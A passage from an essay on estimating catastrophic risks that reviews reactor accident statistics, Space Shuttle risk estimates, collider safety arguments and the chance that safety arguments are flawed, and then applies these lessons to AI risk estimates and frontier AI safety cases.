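The test decisively refutes the claim that the world's reactors have, on the whole, been as safe as the manufacturers' figures. It is much weaker against the claim that a new design is that safe, because the record comes from older reactors. Raju allowed for improvement, but only by up to a factor of 50. If early reactors had an accident every 1,000 reactor-years, a fifty-fold improvement gives 1 in 50,000, which is still almost thirty times Areva's figure. The result therefore depends heavily on that limit. However,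 the manufacturers have no record to support their claim either. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need more than four million reactor-years without an accident to show that the rate is below 7 in 10 million, which would take the world's 400 or so reactors about 10,000 years.

Raju also infers from foreign suppliers' behavior that they do not believe their own risk figures. At the rate claimed for Kudankulam, covering the full 25 billion rupees of liability under Indian law should cost about 2,500 rupees a year for each reactor. Yet the suppliers refused to sell to India because the law exposed them to part of that liability. The inference treats decisions as bets, as Ramsey did. It is suggestive, but a company might also fear that a government would ignore the liability cap after a disaster.

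The number of accidents is itself in dispute:

| Who counts | Core-damage accidents | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5: the same, with three reactors at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Raju | 8: adds two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany | 1 in 1,900 | 10 |

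Raju insists on counting Fukushima's reactors separately because each contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is right for estimating the average risk per reactor. But Raju's formula assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three Fukushima accidents, so counting them as one is safer for the test. Counting Chernobyl is also debatable, since Rasmussen's team had not studied reactors of its Soviet type.

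Wheatley and colleagues, three of whom work at ETH Zürich and one at the Leibstadt nuclear plant, used near misses to make up for the shortage of accidents. Analysts estimate the probability that each near miss would have ended in core damage, and these probabilities are added, so ten events with a 1 in 100 chance each count as a tenth of an accident. By this measure, the accident rate at US reactors fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island, when operators improved their plants, and it now agrees with PRA estimates of less than 1 in 10,000.

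This is the best evidence that PRA figures have become more accurate, but it isn't independent. The analysts take the probability that a near miss would have become a meltdown from PRA models, so a danger missing from the models can also be missing from the check. For Japan, South Korea and India, for example, near misses and other incidents give a rate of about 1 in 7,000 without the March 2011 events at Fukushima and a neighbouring plant, and about 1 in 740 with them.

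### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight and killed its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. Working engineers said about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers said 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, as Feynman, in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. (Even the official figure is uncertain. A NASA director told the Los Angeles Times for *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that it had been 1 in 10,000.)

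A safety officer had collected better evidence by counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed Challenger. Feynman thought a fair failure rate for a mature design was 1 in 50, or perhaps a little under 1 in 100 if engineers took special care. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk to between 1 in 25 and 1 in 50. NASA officials objected that the rockets in the count had carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

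Officials also treated each safe return as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the rocket's joints, in one case through a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut through its full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

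Several groups made more formal estimates, which Benjamin and colleagues collect in a longer version of their paper:

| Date | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach with more failure data | 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | PRA of some of the Shuttle's systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar PRA, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
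| 2003–2010 | Full PRA | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA then used its final model, which drew on everything engineers had learned in 30 years of flights, to calculate what the risk had been at earlier dates. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) puts the risk of the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12. The risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after engineers fixed problems that accidents had revealed, but it sometimes rose. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, more foam of the kind that destroyed Columbia in 2003 broke off and hit the Shuttle, and the total risk went up by about 80%.

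The managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500 compared with the Shuttle's full record of two losses in 135 flights, and by a factor of about 8,000 compared with the hindsight figure for the first flight. The 1983 estimate, which used failure data, was within a factor of three of the hindsight figure. The 1998 estimate was about three to four times lower than that of the full PRA that followed, even though the PRA covered a Shuttle that NASA had since made safer. Together with the reactor study, these comparisons suggest that formal models with component data were off by factors of roughly 3 to 10, while a figure with no analysis behind it was off by a factor of thousands.

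### How far to trust that comparison

The hindsight figures come from a model too. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 10 on each of the first 24 flights, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing them all safely, so either NASA was lucky or the hindsight figure is somewhat too high. The figure has also varied. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report of NASA's study that gave 1 in 9 for the first nine flights. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is still far too low by any of these measures.

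Formal modeling may not explain why the better estimates were accurate. The engineers who told Feynman 1 in 100 were not quoting a PRA, and their figure was within a factor of ten of the rate calculated in hindsight. The estimate based on the record of older rockets was at least as close. Like the 1983 analysis, these estimates were informed by real failures. Engineers' estimates for a single component could also be badly wrong. For the Shuttle's main engines, staff at the manufacturer estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per flight, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

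Other cases fall outside the range of 3 to 10. Boeing calculated that the lithium-ion batteries of its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Raju notes that it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate. General Electric's figure of 1 in 400 trillion also came from an analysis, and both manufacturers were estimating the safety of their own products.

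Risk estimates have also been too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, a NASA risk assessment put the chance of a successful Moon landing at less than 5%. According to Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the agency's head feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo then landed six crews and brought them all home. Jones, a NASA engineer, argues that this success persuaded the agency it didn't need risk estimates, which led it to choose a dangerous design for the Shuttle. Nobody can rerun the programme to test that claim, but the Apollo figure shows that a PRA can be far too pessimistic, especially if engineers go on to fix the faults it identifies.

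### A correction for what the models leave out

Benjamin and colleagues wanted a way to correct a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) before accidents happen. They use the term "unknown and underappreciated" risks for causes of accidents that analysts leave out or rate too low. Both Shuttle losses came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew before Challenger that O-rings could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the spacecraft.

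To measure this part for the Shuttle, they started from the hindsight model, which puts the total risk just before the Challenger flight at about 1 in 10. To reproduce what a careful analyst would have believed before either accident, one of them then replaced the probabilities of a burst solid rocket and a debris strike during ascent with the much lower values that NASA assigned after addressing those faults. The remaining risk was about 1 in 50, so the true risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given at the time. By the 87th flight, the factor had fallen to three.

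Nobody made that 1 in 50 estimate in 1986. The closest real estimate, 1 in 35 in 1983, was somewhat higher, so the factor of five may be a little large for an analyst who used the failure data well. But that factor includes only the two faults that accidents exposed. Any serious fault that never destroyed a Shuttle is missing from both figures in the ratio.

Uncrewed rockets give more data. Across 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, 28% of early launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. A factor like the Shuttle's has been estimated for three of these systems. It was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers built in a great hurry, and 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for Delta, because its designers started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers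 fixed each fault that appeared.

Benjamin and colleagues drew up guidelines from these cases. A team that builds a new system from familiar technology, with little time pressure and with safety as its first priority, should multiply its calculated risk by about two. The factor is about five when the technology is new, time pressure is significant and managers rank cost or schedule at least as high as safety. It can reach ten when the pressure is extreme and the system is well beyond the designers' experience. After about 125 flights or similar cycles of operation, the team can drop the correction if the failure rate has levelled off.

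The guidelines rest on a handful of programmes, most of them in spaceflight, that were chosen for their history of accidents or near misses. That choice probably raises the factors, because a programme with an accurate PRA is less likely to have had an accident and so to be in the sample. Still, other NASA researchers, Cross and Vesely (2018), found a similar pattern in different data. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, they looked at the first two flights of new or heavily modified American rockets from experienced builders and found 15 failures in 151 launches. They explain that a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle, and that the risk on a first flight can be ten times as high.

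Much of what engineering risk models omit is human error. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than fifty failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems and found human error behind most of them. In 1999, a Titan rocket left its satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed a wrong number into the flight software. Checkers missed the mistake, testers used default values instead of the flight values, and launch staff noticed something odd but did not pursue it. Failure rates for valves and engines would not have helped predict this accident.

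### Whether the correction could carry over to a new technology

Benjamin and colleagues say that their correction factors, which multiply a calculated risk, apply only when that risk is consistent with full PRAs of similar systems that have a long operating record. The factors do not apply when analysts have knowingly left important dangers out of the calculation. A fundamentally new technology has no similar systems with such a record, so its developers could not meet the condition when they most needed the correction.

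Multiplying a calculated risk by a factor, rather than adding a fixed amount, makes sense only if unknown risks shrink roughly in proportion to known ones. This can happen because engineers who fix a known danger often reduce unknown ones as well. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began to inspect each Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections also protected crews against meteoroid damage. But if engineers lower the calculated risk by adding more copies of the same safeguard, the figure can fall almost without limit while the danger from anything that could disable every copy at once stays the same. Multiplying General Electric's figure by ten would give 1 in 40 trillion, which is no more believable than the original. For extremely low estimates, it makes more sense to ask how likely the whole calculation is to be wrong, a question that belongs with the arguments from physical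 theory.

The factors also shrink with experience only because engineers can learn from failures. When an unmanned rocket explodes, they can find the fault and make the next one safer. NASA lost two crews before it brought the Shuttle's risk down to about 1 in 90. A global catastrophe may leave no chance to apply what was learned.

AI developers work under several of the conditions that call for the largest factors, including strong competitive pressure and systems that go beyond their designers' experience. The engineering record therefore gives people who adapt PRA to AI good reason to suspect that a low calculated risk of catastrophe is too low, but it doesn't show by how much. Multiplying the risk by ten would not be justified, because the tenfold factor comes from rockets whose engineers could measure how often each one failed. People who adapt PRA to AI have no comparable failure rates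 for most of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and a shared cause is easy to imagine, since many copies of one model may have the same flaw.

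## Safety arguments from physical theory

Physicists have sometimes had to judge the risk of a catastrophe without any accidents, near misses or failed components to count. They have argued instead that the laws of physics rule it out, or that if it could happen, nature would already have caused it many times.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the 1940s, physicists designing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos worried that an explosion might heat the air enough to start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they react with each other. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region produced energy faster than it lost it. Very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because the air is so transparent.

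In a 1946 report, a year after the first bombs exploded, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues compared the energy gains with the energy losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such high temperatures, so they assumed the worst case, in which nuclei react whenever they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains "whatever the temperature", according to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin became thin at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could produce such temperatures.

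The physicist Adrian Kent finds this argument convincing, but he points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that it contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. Konopinski's team thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way, and asked for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

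The well-known odds come from a 1959 magazine interview, in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, about this in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Other accounts overstate how firmly the calculations ruled out a catastrophe. In Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Edward Teller recalls that Konopinski "proved" the reaction could not spread under any circumstances, which is more than the 1946 report concluded.

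### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After some public alarm, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three ways the collider might destroy the world. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops into a state of lower energy and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet of the wrong type could absorb one nucleus after another until it consumed the planet.

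Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing collisions like those in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ such collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC would add about 200 billion in ten years. Since none of the natural collisions has triggered vacuum decay here, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

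The European laboratory CERN later used the same argument for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), launched in 2008. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth. That equals running the LHC's whole planned programme about a hundred thousand times.

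This comparison doesn't account for the speed of the collision products. A cosmic ray usually hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and the products may hardly move. A fast strangelet would almost certainly break up when it hit another nucleus, while a slow one might survive and begin to grow. The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, but if those collisions produced only fast strangelets, its survival is not evidence that slow ones are safe.

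In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) looked for collisions in nature that resemble those in a collider. Occasionally two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy collide head-on in space. If they made a slow strangelet, it would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star. The strangelet would then consume the star, and this would probably look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Even if strangelets caused one extra supernova for every two of these, a single RHIC collision would have at most a 1 in 10 billion billion chance of making a slow strangelet. RHIC would make about 20 billion collisions a year, so the annual risk would be at most 1 in 500 million.

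This figure is an upper bound, like the one from a clean record, and is consistent with no risk. Dar and colleagues nevertheless inferred that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent objected that if the true risk were equal to the bound, RHIC would probably destroy the Earth within that time. Over the planned ten years the bound is 2 in 100 million. With a world population of 6 billion, that allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The weakest bound that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon's survival allows 60,000 expected deaths. In their first draft they wrote that even weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it.

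Jaffe and colleagues relied more on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable in large amounts, last long enough as a small lump, have a negative charge and form in a collision violent enough to tear most nuclei apart, and they had separate reasons to doubt each condition. They conceded that certain assumptions would get around the astronomical bounds. If strangelets decayed after a ten-millionth of a second, for example, those made in space would vanish before they reached a star, while one made in a laboratory might still have time to do harm. But such an assumption only removes a piece of evidence for safety, without making strangelets any more likely. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, agreed that the loopholes left the theoretical arguments intact.

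The cosmic ray argument also covers only collisions that have already happened naturally. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of experts, reports the argument that vacuum decay would already have happened naturally if technology could cause it, and the opposing argument that a sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics allows. Some invitees refused to take part because they feared that journalists would use the results to suggest that today's colliders are dangerous.

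### What survivors can infer

Suppose vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every region would be gone by now, but anyone still alive would live in one that had escaped and, like us, would find no record of such a catastrophe there. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, concluded that the Earth's survival alone is therefore no evidence that such catastrophes are rare. This bias in the evidence is called an observer selection effect, and it arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

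The observation selection effect also weakens the argument that humanity must face little natural risk because it has survived so long. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this to the geological record, which can't contain a catastrophe that would have prevented humans from evolving. The effect is much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. Historians could have recorded a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence about the risk.

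One remedy is to use evidence that would exist whether or not we had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom note that if another planet in the solar system had collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, astronomers would still detect its gravity. The supernova bound also uses such evidence, because strangelets could have destroyed many distant stars without harming us. Vacuum decay is harder to assess this way, because it would arrive at the speed of light and nobody could observe it beforehand.

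Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk of vacuum decay from the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay frequently destroyed regions of space, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They used estimates of when habitable planets formed to calculate that such a catastrophe happens less than about once in a billion years. They then put the annual risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion, because the Brookhaven review had estimated that natural collisions would cause disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders would.

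Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* soon identified a flaw in this correction. The main objection is that most catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If they strike at a constant rate, planets that formed early and late have the same chance of surviving the few billion years that observers need to evolve, so we cannot infer the rate from the Earth's late formation. The objection has less force against vacuum decay, which would also destroy the gas from which a planet would form. Kent also showed that the factor of a thousand was not reliable. On the Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions it was only ten, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being true was anywhere near as small as 1 in a trillion.

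### Three arguments about black holes

In 1999 physicists assured people that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for safety then changed. In 2001 two groups of theorists showed that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that they would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, a process Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. In 2004 a pioneer of black hole evaporation theory questioned Hawking radiation, and CERN commissioned new work.

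In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered with a series of arguments, each of which assumes that the previous one has failed.

The first argument is that the black holes would decay. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles. Such a black hole should disappear in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. This reasoning doesn't depend on the details of Hawking's derivation, which is useful because no experiment has yet been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation.

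If black holes produced by the LHC were stable, most would have an electric charge, because the quarks that collide to make them are charged. Cosmic rays would also make charged black holes, and physicists understand well how matter slows charged objects. The Earth would stop those with up to about half the maximum mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Both would have been collecting black holes for billions of years, yet both still exist. This evidence has a selection effect, since we would not be here to observe it otherwise, but many other stars like the Sun have also survived. To be dangerous, a black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating, although both processes depend on much the same physics.

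Finally, Giddings and Mangano suppose that the black holes are both stable and neutral, and calculate how fast they would grow. Extra dimensions would make gravity much stronger at short distances. If the extra strength disappears beyond about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the remaining life of the Sun to become dangerous. If it extends further, the black hole could grow faster, but cosmic rays would then also have made black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones. Those black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago. Astronomers know of such stars more than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. Between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, both calculations show no danger. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible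 in the stars, so errors would tend to exaggerate the risk.

*Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) extended the analysis to a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. According to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024), it found that black holes would still grow too slowly to matter if there are more than six dimensions, and that evidence from stars again supports the case for safety.

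The physics is impressive, but the people who checked it had an interest in the outcome. Mangano worked at CERN, as did four of the five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety. Johnson points out that about half of the world's particle physicists do research there, which leaves few disinterested experts. John Ellis, a member of the review group, told a magazine in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". His remark could mean that the group was biased, or only that the cosmic ray argument is strong enough to resolve each new worry.

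### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader estimating the risk also has to allow for the chance that the argument is unsound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument is either sound or not, so

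P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would almost certainly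 be why nobody expected it.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, but a paper with a serious error can still reach the right conclusion.

To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model that includes some bodies and leaves out others, and then calculate the orbit. The argument is sound if the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M) and the calculation is correct (C):

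P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

If the theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the argument has about a 1 in 500 chance of being unsound.

Calculations go wrong even when lives depend on them. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong for about 1 to 2% of the drugs they give. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. Many errors, however, would change the bound by a factor of two without affecting the conclusion.

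On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory but left the breakdown of lithium-7 out of their model, and that reaction turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The laboratory that designed the bomb had also produced the calculation about igniting the air. That calculation's conclusion would still have held for a bomb two or three times as powerful as planned, because it applied at any temperature, but it could have been wrong if Konopinski's team had left out an important reaction.

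Theories fail less often, and the experts who rely on them are unlikely to notice when they do. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. It is more than a hundred times older than that. Kelvin's estimate left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

Ord and colleagues then calculated what it would take for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. P(X) is at least as large as the second term of the formula, P(X|not A) × P(not A). With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, keeping the expected deaths below some limit *l* requires

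P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ *l* / 6.5 billion.

If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, a very lenient limit, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a further argument, and wanted more analysis before the LHC started. CERN went ahead, and the LHC has since run at close to its full energy. The absence of a disaster so far is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would have survived one to observe it.

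### How much the formula can establish

The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the number that people know least about. If the report's figure is one in a billion and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total can be almost anything:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
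| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

If the argument is flawed, readers are left with whatever they would have believed without it, and they may have other good reasons to expect no harm. For black holes at the LHC to cause a catastrophe, space would need extra dimensions of the right size, and the black holes would have to form, last and grow quickly. Someone who thinks each of these improbable could defend a figure far below 0.15%, but would be relying on another argument that could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues have therefore shown that nobody should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, but not that one in a million is right. They chose their numbers only as an illustration.

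Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate. An argument might imply that a catastrophe is almost certain. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would be 50% likely in that case, the estimate falls to about 99.95%. If the argument gives 10% instead, the same doubt raises the estimate only to 10.04%. Ord and colleagues find that doubt raises the estimate because they consider arguments for extremely low probabilities, such as one in a billion, and almost any other figure is higher.

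Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This works for pencils, but somebody still has to decide when a mechanism is plausible enough that they no longer cancel. A collider is a harder case because physicists had described how it might destroy the Earth, and Kent notes that its discoveries might also save many lives in ways nobody can foresee.

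The same reasoning applies to doubts about Ord and colleagues' own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they are right and the probability is one in a million. The average is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

A second argument can make a safety case more reliable if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But arguments can fail from a common cause. Giddings and Mangano's first two arguments both rely on quantum mechanics near a black hole, so one mistake about that could undermine both. Their third is more independent because it uses the observed ages of stars and the behaviour of gravity and matter at larger distances, which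 physicists have tested. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" assesses the risk. They think such checks could often reduce the chance of an error by several orders of magnitude.

### Applying this to AI

The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the more seriously people should take a warning about it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accepts that this principle could seem to forbid almost anything if tiny probabilities count, but replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The worry about a one in a billion estimate therefore hardly arises for AI. Argument failure matters here instead because any argument about an AI catastrophe is far more likely to be unsound than the physics of black holes.

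No theory predicts the behaviour of advanced AI as reliably as electromagnetism predicts how a charged particle slows down in rock. AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because nature has not already built billions of such systems for people to observe. Suppose someone argues that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a reader thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound. If the reader would otherwise believe the chance is 2%, their combined estimate is 6%. If they would otherwise believe it is 30%, their combined estimate is 20%. The reader's judgement about everything outside the argument matters at least as much as the argument itself, and allowing for error can raise or lower the estimate. A person with a detailed argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone should also lower their estimate to allow for a mistake.

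The original problem also arises when a developer claims that an AI system is extremely safe. Developers can argue in a structured "safety case" that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks and found that confidence in the conclusion could fall towards zero when many claims all had to be true. Twenty independent claims that are each 95% certain have a 36% chance of all being true. Confidence falls less when either of two claims would be enough, such as that the model cannot carry out an attack or that safeguards would stop it.

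According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, even 95% confidence in an entire safety case would be very hard to reach and could still be far too low for a high-risk system. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in a safety case that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000. If the chance would be 1 in 1,000 were the case unsound, the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000, almost all of it from the 5% chance that the case is wrong.

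## Climate and epidemic simulations tested against data

Cowen argued that warnings about AI fail to meet the standard set by models of climate change and COVID-19. Climate scientists have more than a century of thermometer readings and physical traces of much older climates. Epidemiologists could compare their COVID-19 forecasts with actual outcomes every week.

### How sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide

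Climate sensitivity is how much the average global temperature would rise in the long term if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1979 a report for the US National Research Council concluded that it was probably between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and for the next forty years scientists found it hard to narrow that range.

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, and the planet warms until it sends that much more energy back to space. If each degree of warming sends out another 1.3 watts per square metre, the planet warms by 4/1.3, or about 3.1°C. The 1.3 is uncertain because it depends on how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to warming, and clouds are the largest source of that uncertainty.

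High sensitivities are hard to rule out partly because this division turns equal errors in the 1.3 into unequal errors in the sensitivity, with the larger error on the high side. Studies of clouds and other processes leave the 1.3 uncertain by roughly 0.44 in either direction. At 1.74 watts per degree the sensitivity is 2.3°C, or 0.8°C below the central value. At 0.86 it is almost 4.7°C, or 1.6°C above the central value.

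In 2020, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined the process studies with evidence from the warming since the nineteenth century and from past climates. The warming since the nineteenth century is the strongest evidence against a low sensitivity. It is weaker evidence against a high one, because air pollution has hidden an uncertain amount of the warming. Past climates, especially the last ice age, give the strongest evidence against a high sensitivity. About 21,000 years ago, the world was some 5 to 7°C colder, with much less carbon dioxide in the air. A sensitivity of 6°C would fit this evidence only if the cooling matched the largest published estimate and the ice sheets had less than half the effect on temperature that most studies estimate.

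Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence using Bayes' theorem. For each possible sensitivity, they calculated how well it fitted each kind of evidence and multiplied the results. The median estimate was 3.1°C, with a 66% chance that the true value is between 2.6 and 3.9°C and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3 and 4.7°C.

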